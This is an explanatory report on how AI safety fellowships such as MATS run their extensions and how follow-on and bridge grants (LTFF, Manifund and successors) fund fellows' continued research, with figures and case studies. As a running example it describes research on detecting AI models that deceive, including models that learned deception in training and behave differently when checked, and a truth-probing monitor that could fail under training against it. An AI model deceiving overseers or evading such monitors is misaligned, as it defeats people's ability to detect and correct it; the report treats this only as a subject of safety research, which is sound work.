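# Fellowship extensions and follow-on grants in AI safety research: do they make up for short terms?

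## What is a fellowship extension, and what problem is it meant to solve?

AI safety research is the study of how advanced AI systems might cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Many people enter the field through a fellowship, a short, full-time research post, usually with a stipend, in which a newcomer works on a project guided by an experienced researcher. The fixed first term, called the main phase, tends to last nine to twelve weeks. Several programmes then offer an extension, a further period of funded and supported research that typically runs for four to twelve months. Extensions are offered because some research takes longer than the main phase allows. It is less clear whether fellows spend the extra months on research of that kind or mostly on finishing what they began in the main phase.

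The best-documented programme is MATS, a charity with offices in Berkeley and London. By MATS's own count, 631 researchers have taken part since late 2021. It planned its summer 2026 term, the largest so far, for 120 fellows and 100 mentors. Older MATS documents call the fellows "scholars". Pivotal runs a nine-week fellowship in London for about 25 people at a time, and ERA runs a ten-week one in Cambridge. AI companies also have programmes. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, takes fellows for four months and has had more than 200 since early 2025.

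A mentor is usually a working researcher at a company, institute or non-profit who supervises fellows alongside that job. Mentors pick their fellows from the applicants and have a large say in what they work on. When Rocket, Gil and colleagues (2023), who ran the summer 2023 term at MATS, surveyed fellows, about a quarter said they had total control over their research direction, another quarter chose it from a list or were assigned it, and the rest fell somewhere in between. MATS tells fellows to expect at least an hour a week with their mentor. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, gives a median of two hours for that term. Research managers, staff members who check in with fellows about plans and obstacles, cover some of what mentors have no time for.

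MATS requires fellows to write a research plan halfway through and give a presentation at the end, but it does not require a paper. *Scholar Symposium Talk* (2023), MATS's brief for the closing presentation, told fellows that incomplete results were fine. Other programmes ask for more. LASR Labs, a 13-week programme in London, expects every team to submit a paper. Most MATS fellows want one too, since future employers can look at a publication. At the end of the summer 2023 term, 75% of MATS fellows still named their publication record as an obstacle to a career in the field.

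### Counting the weeks

The most recent MATS term lasted ten working weeks, from 28 September to 4 December 2026. According to MATS's *Autumn 2026* page, Anthropic's mentors pitch projects to their fellows, who spend about a week trying some of them out and start work on a definite project in week two. Other mentors offer a shortlist or talk through ideas with each fellow, but choosing a project still takes about a week.

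The fellow then has to get code running, arrange access to models and computing power, and often reproduce someone else's result for comparison. This setup might take two days for a fellow who inherits a mentor's working code and three weeks for one who has to collect new data. A week is a rough allowance.

The research plan is due in the middle of the term. In summer 2024, the term began on 17 June and the plan was due on 19 July, the end of week five. MATS's *Research Plan* (2024), the brief for that assignment, asked for two to five pages describing a way AI could cause a catastrophe (a "threat model"), how the project would make that less likely (a "theory of change"), and the planned activities and outputs. MATS estimated that this would take five to eight hours. The plan's due date matters more than its length, because a fellow who settled on a project at the end of week one and spent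 a week setting up has about three weeks of experiments to draw on when writing it. In 2024, the plan was also the basis for a grant application to pay for the months after the term.

The closing presentation itself also takes little time. In 2023 it was a five-minute talk with five minutes of questions, and MATS suggested three to four hours of preparation. By the Summer 2025 term the programme had grown to 98 fellows, who all showed a poster, and a few gave spotlight talks. But fellows have to stop their experiments before they can present the results, and the last analysis, the figures and the event take up most of week ten.

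If a fellow spends one of the ten weeks choosing a project, one setting up and one wrapping up, about seven are left for experiments. Seminars and discussion groups take up a little of that time. In winter 2023–24, the median fellow went to four of seven weekly strategy discussions, each lasting an hour or an hour and a half. A fellow who also wants a full draft of a paper by the end would have to write it in the same seven weeks. In a comment on the retrospective for that winter, a MATS staff member described fellows in the main phase as "incredibly time crunched to get a research project done".

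LASR Labs offers a useful comparison, because its whole calendar serves the paper. It sets aside a "week 0" for choosing a project and then gives a team of three or four people twelve weeks to write and submit. That is 36 to 48 person-weeks for one paper. A MATS fellow who works alone has ten, including the week of choosing. (Many MATS fellows do collaborate, and four people rarely get four times as much done as one, so the gap is smaller than the raw numbers suggest.)

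Lengthening a term increases research time by a larger proportion than it increases the term itself, because choosing a project and setting it up take about as long in a long term as in a short one. When a programme moves from ten weeks to twelve, as MATS will for its winter 2027 term, both added weeks can go to research, which raises research time from seven weeks to nine. Six more months on the same project would add about 26 weeks, almost four times the seven weeks available for experiments in a ten-week term. A fellow who starts a new project in the extension has to spend some of that time setting up again.

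### The easier question

Seven weeks is enough for a real result if the question is the right size. Suppose a fellow wants to know whether people could catch an AI model deceiving them by looking at the model's internal activity as it writes an answer.

One version of the question can be answered within the fellowship's term. The fellow instructs a freely available model to answer some factual questions falsely and others truthfully, then tests whether a simple statistical classifier can identify the false answers using only the model's internal activity. The fellow writes the questions, records the activity, trains the classifier on half of the data and tests it on the other half. Each step takes days. Because the fellow already knows which answers are false, the classifier's accuracy can be reported as a percentage.

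The other version, the one that matters for safety, would test whether the classifier also catches a model that learned to deceive during training, without being instructed to, and that behaves differently when it expects a check. There is no ready-made set of labelled lies for this. The fellow would first have to train several models in ways that might produce deception, then establish that they are deceiving and not just mistaken or playing a part, and only then try the classifier on them. Any of those training runs could fail, and a fellow who discovers in week six that the models were only confused will have very little to show in week ten.

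The first version is a proxy problem, an easier question that a researcher works on in place of the intended one. Most science uses proxies, and the easier question may well be the right place to start, but its results may not carry over to the harder one. Lies a model is instructed to tell may leave quite different traces in it from deception it learned in training, in which case a classifier with 95% accuracy on the first could be useless on the second. Testing whether the results carry over is part of the harder question, and the term ends before anyone gets to it.

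MATS does not tell fellows to choose the easy version. Graders of the 2024 research plan could award 60 of 100 points for explaining the risk and how the project would reduce it, and 40 for activities and outputs that were specific, measurable and achievable in the time available. Fellows could count the extension as part of that time where appropriate. Still, someone with the second question would have to guess at the activities and outputs, which someone with the first could fill in confidently. This fits the marks from summer 2023, when Rocket, Gil and colleagues found that fellows lost the most points on the threat model and the theory of change and did better on the practical plan. I would not rely too heavily on those marks, because some of the fellows had no use for the grade and so put little effort into the plan.

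A commenter on that retrospective raised the same worry. A third of the projects were evaluations or demonstrations of what AI models can do, which suggested to the commenter that MATS was drifting towards work with clear feedback and legible results, at the expense of more speculative research. Another commenter disagreed, pointing out that MATS focused at the time on "prosaic" alignment, meaning safety work on current kinds of AI systems. Counting projects by topic cannot settle the dispute, because every topic includes both easy and hard questions.

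### What the extra months are for

MATS addressed the shortage of time in 2022 by arranging for a cohort that had started in Berkeley to continue in London. Open Philanthropy made this possible in October 2022 with a grant of $457,380 to Conjecture, a London AI safety company, for office space and operations support (*Conjecture — SERI MATS Program in London*, 2022). It later gave Conjecture another $245,000 so that the third cohort could do the same. Besides its researchers, London had the advantage of Britain's visa rules. According to MATS's retrospective on its spring 2024 extension, fellows could get a visa for up to six months of independent research in Britain, whereas the United States typically limited foreign visitors to three.

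An extension comes from the fellowship programme itself, and the fellow normally keeps a mentor, a research manager and office access as well as receiving money. A follow-on grant comes from an outside funder and pays for continuing work begun in a fellowship. The usual source was the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which was for years a main funder of individual AI safety researchers and closed in August 2026. A bridge grant is a follow-on grant meant mainly to support the researcher until their next job, degree or grant begins. These categories have overlapped. In 2023 and 2024, MATS looked for outside funding, typically from the LTFF or Open Philanthropy, when deciding whom to admit to its extension, so a fellow could be in the extension and on an LTFF grant at the same time. MATS now arranges the money, according to its *Frequently asked questions* page.

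People who defend these arrangements tend to conflate three aims. The most obvious is to let fellows finish their work. Almost all the fellows in the spring 2024 extension joined to continue their research, because they felt that they had only just built up momentum in ten weeks and were far from publishable results. The second aim is to give people an income and time to apply for jobs between positions. The third is to make harder research possible, including projects that nobody would sensibly start with only seven weeks for experiments.

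That last aim is hard to find in what MATS has written. *Extension Program Manager* (2026), a MATS job advertisement from May 2026, describes the extension as providing time and infrastructure to carry research "through to completion and beyond", a bridge into full-time safety work, and a good environment for professional growth. Only the words "and beyond" leave room for harder research. The advertisement lists the typical results as at least one publication at a major machine learning conference and a secured next career step, and a fellow could achieve both without moving on from the proxy problem. Still, some features of the extension ought to suit harder research, such as fewer events and more autonomy. Sara Price, a fellow from spring 2024, valued it for "more time to explore independently".

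The aims can help each other, since a finished paper may lead to a job and a steady income may give someone the confidence to try a difficult question. But success at one doesn't show success at another. A bridge grant succeeds if the researcher is still in the field when the next job begins, even if they made no research progress. A fellow who spends eight months studying learned deception may learn a great deal but finish with neither a paper nor a job offer.

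### Completion, a second project or widening

To judge whether extra time makes up for a short term, one has to look at how the research question changed. Suppose the fellow with the lie classifier gets six more months. She might repeat the test on three more models, add the comparisons that reviewers ask for and submit the paper. This is completion, which strengthens the work without changing the question. She might instead submit what she has and begin a separate study of, say, whether models give worse advice to users who make spelling mistakes. This is a second project of the same size, which she could equally well have done in another ten-week fellowship. Or she might build the models that deceive without instruction and test whether her classifier works on them. Only this third option is widening, which means using extra time to take on a harder or more general question than the one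 answered in the main phase.

The line between completing a project and widening its question is not always sharp. Testing three more models, for example, makes a result somewhat more general, which could be called a small widening. A reasonable rule is to classify new experiments by their purpose. Experiments that mainly protect the original claim against doubt are part of completing the project. The question has widened if the experiments answer something the original claim left open, and that claim would stand whatever the results.

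Counting papers would be much easier, but the count can mislead. A fellow who does a second small project ends up with two papers, while one who expands the first project may have one or none. Paper length is no better a measure, because appendices grow when reviewers ask for more checks of the same claim. Citations depend on how many people work on a topic and how long a paper has been out. MATS (2026) reported more than 160 papers and 7,800 citations in January; later in the year its website gave more than 220 papers and 19,000 citations. New papers account for some of the increase in citations, but old ones keep collecting them without any further work by their authors. Even LASR Labs, which exists to produce papers, warns applicants that two projects carried out equally well can differ enormously in importance.

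Each of these figures has some value, because it is difficult to credit an extension with a hard question that leads to nothing anyone can read or check. But they should be accompanied by a comparison of the fellow's question at the end of the main phase with the one at the end of the extension. Some MATS fellows have material for this comparison, because the 2024 research plan had to cover the activities planned for the term and outline possible work afterwards, and MATS allowed fellows to publish it.

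## How does the MATS extension work, and who gets one?

The research plan is also a fellow's first step towards an extension. After submitting it, the fellow gets the mentor's endorsement and applies. According to MATS, accepted fellows start the extension about two weeks after the main phase ends. The autumn 2026 main phase ended on 4 December, so those fellows' extensions start around 18 December.

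### Plan, endorsement, decision

In winter 2023–24, ten former fellows graded the plans. Rocket and colleagues report a median grade of 76 out of 100 and write that the grades "occasionally" informed decisions about the extension. Grades probably count for more now. In March 2025, MATS told applicants that its decisions depended largely on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the plan, in which the fellow and the reviewers do not know each other's identities.

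A fellow writes the plan after about three weeks of experiments, and it is five weeks old by the end of the main phase. By then the project may have failed, or the fellow may have found a better question. MATS can partly correct for this because it also considers "other supplementary information", though it doesn't specify what that includes.

The mentor's endorsement deserves a lot of weight because the mentor has seen the later work. MATS wrote in an older version of its FAQ that its executives usually defer to the mentor's judgement. But mentors tend to be generous. When MATS asked them in winter 2023–24 how strongly they believed each fellow should get support to continue, the average answer was 8.1 out of 10. Mentors may also benefit from an extension, since a fellow who stays on can keep contributing to their research agenda. And as Rocket and colleagues point out, a fellow may hide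 problems from a mentor who will later have a say in whether the fellow can continue.

An extension usually lasts six months but can last twelve. In a May 2026 job advertisement, MATS mentions a separate selection for "further extensions", so at least some fellows have to pass another review to stay longer. MATS now also offers the MATS Residency, which takes up to 30 researchers a year for 6 to 24 months and is open to outsiders too. According to MATS's *A home for long-horizon AI safety research that reduces catastrophic risk*, the Residency is meant for problems that take years.

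### Less mentoring, more research management

During the extension, MATS pays fellows a stipend and covers their housing and the computing power for their experiments. It also provides office space and a research manager. Mentors stay involved, but fellows see less of them. In its retrospective on the spring 2024 extension, MATS passed on that cohort's advice that future fellows should expect mentors to engage "much less frequently" than in the main phase and should agree in advance on how much help they will get.

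The extension also has fewer events and fixed commitments. Most fellows in spring 2024 liked this because it left them free to run experiments and write, but some felt isolated. The London office had weekly lightning talks, regular talks by outside organisations and a visit to Google DeepMind, but these did little for the 45% of the cohort who worked remotely. Afterwards, MATS considered adding soft deadlines and regular sessions for the whole cohort to share progress. One group of fellows had been building on an earlier fellow's research without knowing that person, and MATS thought an early introduction could have saved them several weeks.

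Research managers make up for some of the missing mentor time. They now work with fellows in the main phase too, but the role began in the autumn 2023 extension. Until then, MATS had offered optional one-to-one sessions on subjects such as productivity and career planning, run by staff who did not usually talk to mentors. That autumn, MATS's programme coordinator in London introduced compulsory weekly check-ins about the research itself for every fellow under Ethan Perez, a mentor who works at Anthropic. The check-ins covered the project's progress, any obstacles, whether the fellow needed more compute, and any feedback for Perez. The coordinator summarised the answers in a weekly report.

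Perez found that the notes supplied "almost all of the value" of his own one-to-one check-ins. MATS expanded the model to the whole programme that winter, and by spring 2024 it had two full-time research managers in London and offered their support to all 36 extension fellows. The fellows found this support more helpful than it had been in the main phase. MATS attributes much of the difference to fellows having less contact with their mentors during the extension.

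How far a research manager can replace a mentor depends on what the fellow needs. In spring 2024 the managers focused on weekly meetings and on helping fellows prepare conference papers, which helps someone who already has a result. A fellow who is deciding whether to drop a proxy problem for the harder question needs advice from someone who knows the field. Forty percent of the mentors who had worked with a research manager the previous winter suggested that their manager could use more research experience. In response, MATS made prior research experience a key factor in hiring.

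### Why London?

London became the centre of the extension largely because of visa rules. Most fellows spent the main phase in Berkeley, and about half of MATS fellows come from outside the United States. In September 2024, MATS told applicants that they could stay in the country for up to 90 days under the visa waiver programme, or up to 180 on a B-1 business visitor visa. Ten weeks in Berkeley use up 70 days, which would have left a fellow on the visa waiver with about three weeks. Even the B-1 was too short for both phases, since the winter 2023–24 term began on 8 January and its extension ended on 25 July, 199 days later. Britain allowed six months, which was enough for the four-month extension.

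London also appealed to fellows because it has the largest group of AI safety researchers outside the San Francisco Bay Area, because some mentors live in or near the British time zone, and because they could stay with others from their cohort. Fellows worked at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a shared office for safety researchers.

Even so, the fellows never all worked in London. When MATS admitted the 36 fellows for spring 2024, about 20 planned to work at LISA. About 16 did, four stayed in Berkeley, and the other 16 worked remotely, mostly for visa or personal reasons. Some who signed up for a desk in London hardly used it.

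The visa argument has since weakened. MATS now supports J-1 exchange visitor visas for fellows who come to the United States but does not offer visa support for London. The six months of research permitted in Britain would also only just cover a six-month extension and be far too short for a twelve-month one. London was still the default in March 2025, but MATS now encourages extension fellows to choose between Berkeley, London and Washington, DC, and lets them work remotely if their mentor agrees.

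### When MATS took over the funding

In spring 2024, MATS still asked fellows to bring outside funding. This saved MATS the expense and gave it a second opinion on each fellow's research. Rocket and colleagues describe outside funding as an "external evaluation" of that research.

That second opinion may have determined most of the outcomes. The LTFF agreed to fund 30 fellows and five others already had grants, for a total of 35, and MATS accepted 36 of the 50 fellows who applied for the extension. The two groups may not be the same people, and Open Philanthropy may have funded some of those accepted, but MATS probably didn't reject many fellows who already had a grant.

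In September 2024, MATS was still advertising a four-month extension, with a mentor's endorsement and external funding as the main conditions. By March 2025, the extension lasted six to twelve months, and a review of the research plan had replaced external funding as a main condition.

It is unclear when MATS began funding every extension. MATS called the extension "fully-funded" when it advertised the summer 2026 term, which had a January deadline. In the older FAQ, which already listed dates for the winter 2026 term, MATS still told fellows to secure their own funding. But that page also had leftover dates from summer 2025, so the instruction may have been out of date.

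Open Philanthropy's page for *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* (2024), a pair of awards worth $3.4 million to support the programme, also lists two grants from 2025. These gave MATS another $2.3 million for research projects by the winter 2024–25 cohort, whose extension fell in 2025. Some of that money probably went to the extension. If so, Open Philanthropy had moved by 2025 from judging fellows one at a time to paying MATS for a whole group.

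MATS did not explain the change in its announcements, but the old system had drawbacks. Fellows had to apply for grants during a main phase that was already short. More of them named funding as an obstacle to their careers at the end of the winter 2023–24 term than at the start. Extension fellows were also invoiced individually for desks at LISA, which made extra work for everyone. Lengthening the extension to as much as a year would have made these problems worse.

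MATS gave up having plans judged by a grantmaker with other uses for the money. A grantmaker can decide that a competent plan is a worse investment than an unrelated project. MATS's reviewers may judge the quality of plans just as strictly, but they are choosing among fellows MATS has already selected and trained.

### Two figures of 80%

Recent extension cohorts have had 70 to 80 fellows, about twice as many as in spring 2024. The share of fellows who get an extension is less clear, because MATS has published two similar figures. It reports on its FAQ page that about 80% of *applicants to the extension* got in. But when it advertised the autumn 2026 term in May, it wrote that "over 80% of fellows" receive an extension, which would be a share of the whole cohort.

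If MATS accepts about 80% of extension applicants, fewer than 80% of fellows will get an extension unless everyone applies. In winter 2023–24, 13 of the 63 fellows didn't apply. MATS accepted 36 of the other 50, which was 72% of applicants but 57% of the cohort.

The best recent count comes from autumn 2025, when MATS reported that 75 of the 98 fellows (77%) from its summer term were continuing. If 80% of applicants were accepted, about 94 of the 98 would have had to apply. That is high but possible, now that applying no longer requires finding a grant. A few months later, MATS said that approximately 75% of fellows continue. In August 2026, when it opened applications for the following winter, MATS gave the figure as "more than 80% of candidates who apply", which again matches the FAQ.

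MATS probably accepts about four in five extension applicants, and about three-quarters of each cohort probably continue. The share offered an extension could be slightly above three-quarters, since some fellows may turn one down to take a job.

Given these numbers, the extension selection removes a minority at the bottom, so MATS's description of extension fellows as the strongest from the main phase is a bit generous. Getting into MATS is much harder. In winter 2023–24, it accepted 15% of 429 applicants.

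### Do the plan grades predict anything?

If the review of the research plan has replaced the judgement of outside funders, it matters whether the grades are any good. Rocket and colleagues published grades while the spring 2024 extension was still running, too early to compare them with what fellows went on to do. The only comparison is in *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?*, an unsigned 2026 analysis. (SRP and FRP are MATS's abbreviations for successive versions of the research plan.) It uses individual grades and mentor ratings that MATS would normally keep private, but it is not on MATS's website. It also has publication data for 100 fellows from summer 2025, two more than MATS counts in that cohort. Its results are therefore less reliable than MATS's own published figures.

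The analysis uses rank correlations, which measure how closely the order of fellows by plan grade matches their order by mentor rating. A value of +1 means the two orders are identical, −1 means one is the reverse of the other, and 0 means they are unrelated. Because only the order within a cohort counts, it does not matter that MATS graded different cohorts on different scales.

| Cohort | Main phase | Plan grade and mentor rating | Plan grade and having any publication | Plan grade and number of publications |
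|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | Winter 2024–25 | +0.23 | +0.08 | +0.03 |
| 8.0 | Summer 2025 | +0.11 | −0.03 | −0.04 |
| 9.0 | Winter 2026 | +0.06 | +0.04 | +0.04 |

These relationships are weak. If you picked two fellows from cohort 7.0 at random and guessed that the one with the higher-graded plan also had the higher mentor rating, you would be right about 58% of the time, assuming grades and ratings roughly follow a bell-shaped distribution. The figure would be 54% for cohort 8.0 and 52% for cohort 9.0, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

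The correlation with mentor ratings falls from one cohort to the next, but this may only be noise from small samples, which the analysis lists as one possible explanation for its results. Each correlation with mentor ratings is based on 72 to 98 fellows, and in groups that small, chance alone can easily move a correlation by 0.2 in either direction. Even the +0.23 is only just distinguishable from zero.

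All six correlations with publications are close to zero, and two are negative. Fellows in cohort 9.0 finished the main phase only in March 2026, so many of their papers could not have appeared yet. But the earlier cohorts had more time and show no clearer pattern. If a good grade helps a fellow get an extension, it also gives them more months to publish, so we would expect some positive correlation even if graders couldn't predict who would publish.

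This doesn't quite show that the grades are useless. MATS had already selected these fellows (about 2,200 people applied for some 120 places in summer 2026), and it is harder to predict who will do best among similar people. The grades may also measure something that the other two figures don't. In 2024, most of the points were for explaining a risk from AI and how the project would reduce it. A fellow could do well on that and then struggle with the experiments, or publish several papers on a question that matters little. To find out whether the graders can recognise an important question, someone would have to judge the importance of the finished research, which neither a publication count nor a mentor's general rating measures.

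The analysis recommends keeping the plan, because writing it makes fellows think their project through, but judging fellows' performance by their mentors' ratings. If MATS applied this advice to the extension, the decision would depend even more on the mentors, who picked the fellows and often shaped their projects.

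## What do follow-on and bridge grants pay for?

A fellow who applies for a follow-on grant has to convince funders outside the programme, who could spend the money on something else. Until 2024 these were usually the managers of the LTFF. The fund published a line or two about most of its grants, usually in the applicant's own words, so its records show what fellows said they wanted the extra months for.

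### How an individual grant worked

An applicant to the LTFF described a project, proposed a budget and gave evidence of the right skills, which could be past work, credentials or just a remarkably good application. Proposals on Manifund, a website where researchers publicly ask donors for money, are more detailed. Applicants explain what they want to achieve, how they will spend the money, what they have done before, who else funds them and how the project is most likely to fail.

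One LTFF manager took charge of each application and could consult references. According to Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, who reported on the fund's grants from May 2023 to March 2024, the managers voted on contested cases and leaned towards funding a project if one of them was very keen and the others were neutral. The manager in charge also adjusted the budget. *April 2023*, the report by Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) on the previous 16 months, gives a rule of thumb of paying new grantees about 70% of what they would earn for similar work in industry. Recipients had to arrange their own office space and health insurance. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues report that the fund paid out $5.4 million in 141 grants between May 2023 and March 2024, an average of about $38,000.

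The median applicant in the earlier period heard back within 29 days, but some waited far longer. In mid-2023 the Long-Term Future Fund was short of money and paused about 40% of the grants that met its standard. One applicant commented that they had applied in late April, sent two emails over the next four months and received no reply. The fund apologised for the delay. Response times still vary by funder, from days to months, according to Manifund's *Find funding fast*.

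Recipients report back on what they did. Gabriel Mukobi, a master's student with a $40,680 grant from the LTFF, wrote in a progress report that he had graduated early and so didn't need all of the money. Recipients can report a failed experiment as easily as a finished paper, so in principle a grant gives them more freedom to try a hard question than a fellowship where everyone is expected to produce a paper.

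### Writing the plan for the funder

In winter 2023–24, MATS designed its mid-term research plan around the LTFF application, and many fellows reused parts of the plan when they applied. Thomas Larsen, an LTFF grantmaker, ran a workshop on how the fund made decisions and how much money it had. At the start of the term, 69% of fellows felt unconfident or very unconfident about submitting a grant proposal, and by the end 82% felt confident or very confident.

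According to Rocket and colleagues, 42 fellows applied to the LTFF for extension money and 30 (71%) got it. Another five had arrived with grants they could use for the extension.

Applicants in general did much worse. Zhang and colleagues report that the LTFF accepted 159 of 825 applications (19%) from May 2023 to March 2024. Much of the gap is probably due to who the fellows were rather than what MATS did for them (a selection effect). MATS had already turned away most of its own applicants, and each fellow had a mentor who could vouch for them. The workshop and the tailored plan may have helped too, but nobody compared these fellows with similar applicants who didn't get that help. The fund's managers also knew MATS well, and when they assessed Mukobi, they compared him with "marginal MATS graduates", the ones they were only just willing to fund.

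Fellows had only about six weeks between submitting the plan, around the middle of February, and the start of the extension on 1 April. The median wait of 29 days would fit in that time, but half of applicants could expect to wait longer. Three of the seven published grants to fellows in that extension have an award date in April.

### What 22 fellows' grants were for

The two payout reports list 22 grants, awarded between September 2022 and April 2024, for work after the main phase of MATS. The grants total about $919,000, with a median of about $32,000. Twenty were for three to six months, one was for a year, and one has no stated length.

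| Stated purpose | Grants |
|---|---|
| Continuing a project or line of research from the fellowship | 8 |
| An extension on a given topic, with no indication of whether the project was new | 9 |
| Continuing in a general area, with no project named | 3 |
| New work after the fellowship | 2 |
| A salary while looking for a job | 0 |

The main uncertainty is whether the nine extension grants paid for existing projects. Arjun Panickssery, for example, received $34,100 for four months on the safety implications of language models recognising their own output, but it is unclear from the description whether this was his project in the main phase. Most of the nine probably continued a project, since almost all fellows in the spring 2024 extension joined it to do so. If all nine did, 17 of the 22 grants paid for more work on an existing project.

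A grant to continue a project may not be meant to finish it, and only two of the 22 descriptions include a paper as a goal. One was for Shashwat Goel's research on removing knowledge from models, and the other was for Hoagy Cunningham, who planned to draft a paper and then do further research. Jeremy Gillen asked for six months to continue research begun at MATS on "solving alignment problems in model based RL", where a system learns by trial and error and plans with a model of its surroundings. That sounds much more ambitious than adding a few experiments to a draft. But a one-line description doesn't show whether a fellow broadened their research question, because it leaves out the original question.

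Some fellows may have used their grants to look for work, even though the count for job searches is zero. A fellow with a research project has good reason to put the project on the form, and the stipend covers the rent during a job search either way. The LTFF did pay other people to move between positions. It gave one applicant $12,000 for two months of living expenses while waiting to join a US think tank, and another $20,000 to explore careers in AI governance for three months.

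Joseph Bloom's case shows how a research grant can also serve as a bridge grant. The LTFF gave Bloom, who had excelled on a training course called ARENA, $50,000 for six months of research into the inner workings of a type of AI model. Larsen, who evaluated the application, encouraged Bloom to apply for jobs too, because he thought people usually got more done in an organisation than alone. But Larsen expected Bloom to lose out in a competitive job market, and thought it would be great to fund his independent research if that happened. According to *Regranting in 2026*, two Manifund donors later gave Bloom $25,000 for six more months.

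The sample is also small and incomplete. It includes only grants whose published purpose names MATS, and many fellows evidently left that out. The LTFF funded 30 fellows from the winter 2023–24 cohort, but only seven of its grants from March and April 2024 name MATS. Three other grants from those months were also four-month research stipends, the same length as the extension, and may have gone to fellows from that cohort. Across the two reports, 65 grantees asked the fund not to publish anything about their grants.

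Fellows from other programmes are even harder to identify. One possible example is Kristy Loke, who got $10,000 from the LTFF for two months to complete a project on the state of AI development for GovAI, a research centre that studies how to govern AI. In the same month, the fund gave her $50,000 (five times as much) for her next project, six months of research with a collaborator on AI development and safety.

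### Cadenza Labs runs out of money

Four fellows shared the largest grant in the sample, $167,480 for six months. Kaarel Hänni, Kay Kozaronek, Walter Laurito and Georgios Kaklamanos, who later called themselves Cadenza Labs, had met at MATS. They worked there on extending *Discovering Latent Knowledge*, a paper by Colin Burns and others. The paper describes a method of searching a language model's internal activity for a pattern that tracks whether a statement is true.

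Larsen also evaluated this application, asking whether the project would help with alignment if it succeeded and how likely the team was to succeed. He thought the approach might slightly improve the monitoring of AI systems but would stop working if developers trained a model against it. He also thought the application lacked detail. But Burns himself and another experienced researcher had given the team strong references, and Larsen was keen to give them a chance.

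The LTFF often backed people in this way. Oliver Habryka, another manager, recommended $220,000 for the researcher Alexander Turner despite strong doubts about Turner's research direction, because Turner had produced more insight than Habryka expected. A funder like this lets researchers choose their own questions, which helps those who want to move on to a harder question but doesn't push anyone else to do so.

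Cadenza's grant ran from April to September 2023. For the first half, the team was also in the MATS extension in London. By the end, the four members had two draft papers, improved code for Burns's method, and experiments on how well the method works when prompts are worded differently. They had published little besides two early blog posts.

That autumn they asked for more money on Manifund. The minimum request was three months' salary for four people, to finish some drafts and "tide us over until we secure more permanent funding". In this report's terms, that was a bridge grant that would also pay for completion. The full request was for six months' funding for five people, including office space and computing power. The team warned that, in its experience, engineering and experiments took longer than planned.

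The proposal also includes a hard question that outlasted a grant: "Are we measuring what we think we're measuring?" A method like Burns's could pick up something that happens to match the truth on the test questions but has little to do with what the model believes, much like the lie classifier that works only on instructed lies. Cadenza had been investigating this since April, and its plan for the rest of 2023 was still to make the method more consistent, which it saw as the first step.

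Cadenza's funding ended in September 2023. Zhang and colleagues write that the LTFF's standard for accepting grants peaked at about that time. The team submitted a new application to the fund at the end of October and didn't know when it would get an answer. Neither Cadenza nor any of the four appears in the fund's list of grants up to April 2024, though the list leaves out some grantees and anonymises others. The team also considered applying for European Union research money, but expected that to take about a year.

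Donors on Manifund gave only a small part of what the team had asked for. Cadenza Labs lists gifts including one of $5,000 and one of $100. In its final report on Manifund, the team said the money mostly covered flights, food and housing for two people during a residency at FAR Labs, a shared office in Berkeley. Some went on computing and attending ICML, a major machine learning conference. The two mostly worked on a paper about using clustering to improve methods like Burns's. An ICML workshop accepted the paper, and the team submitted it to a top conference.

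Over a year after the LTFF grant began, Cadenza's main paper was still about improving the method. It is hard to know how much the funding gap contributed. The drafts were already unfinished when the grant ended, and the lead researcher had other projects, some of which the same workshop accepted. But the team had asked for salaries and got only travel costs for two people, so it made sense to pick a paper they could finish.

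Other researchers strung short grants together. The LTFF supported Logan Smith for two years with $40,000 every six months. The grants' published purpose changed from building tools for alignment researchers, to studying how training shapes a model's values, to finding interpretable features inside language models. Renewals gave Smith time for long-term research, but Smith had to keep making the case for funding and could not be sure of getting it for the next six months.

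### What replaced the LTFF

The Long-Term Future Fund had made more than 820 grants, worth just under $35 million, by the time it closed in August 2026. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, its outgoing head writes that it closed partly because other funders had set up large programmes of their own, including grants for career transitions, and because its managers had other valuable things to do. Another reason was that some grants, including those to individuals, created legal complications for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that housed the fund, and took up a disproportionate amount of time.

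The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) had about $3.7 million left. It set aside about $2.8 million for existing applications and similar projects, and about $0.9 million for its replacement, the Transformative AI Fund. EA Funds, which ran the LTFF, also runs the new fund. It has given the new fund a full-time team and promised quick replies, but had not set a target for response times at launch.

The new fund typically gives $10,000 to $150,000, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, and individuals can apply at any time. The money would easily cover a six-month stipend, but the fund is mainly for people who are starting something. EA Funds argues that the field has plenty of ways to find and train people, including fellowships, but far fewer ways to start the organisations that could employ them.

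Some of the LTFF's managers now make grants part-time through the AI Risk Mitigation Fund and Lightcone Commons. Habryka founded Lightcone Commons, a platform where several funders choose projects together. Evaluators rank the projects, each funder decides how much weight to give each evaluator, and funders who want to support the same project split the cost. The participants include the AI Risk Mitigation Fund and the philanthropists Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz.

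The first round was expected to give out $15 million to $25 million, roughly three to five times what the LTFF paid out in the 11 months to March 2024. Individuals can apply, but rounds are planned for about every three months, so a fellow who just misses one could wait longer for the next than the main phase lasts.

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is a much larger funder. Its *Request for Proposals* for technical safety research, issued under the old name, lists sophisticated misbehaviour in language models among its topics, which would suit the fellow who wants to study learned deception. It is unclear how much of Coefficient Giving's money now goes to individual fellows.

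### Is an old project new enough?

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was willing to pay for existing projects at almost any stage. It gave Lisa Thiergart and Monte MacDiarmid $40,000 to turn their finished research on steering language models from blog posts into academic papers. It also gave Sviatoslav Chalnev a second six-month stipend to continue independent interpretability research, this time with more speculative ideas. Such renewals weren't automatic. The LTFF's *The Grant Decision Boundary*, a fictionalised list of grants that the fund only just accepted or rejected, begins with a six-month stipend to continue independent safety research.

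A preference for new projects makes it hardest to fund the completion of existing work. In October 2023, Cadenza's members had two drafts and no salary. People in that position would struggle to describe three months of finishing drafts as a new project, though they might do better by applying as a new organisation. Widening earlier work is easier to present as new. A fellow who has built a classifier for instructed lies can honestly propose a new project on learned deception, citing the classifier as evidence of skill. But an unrelated second project of the same modest size would also count as new, and would be easier to plan and explain.

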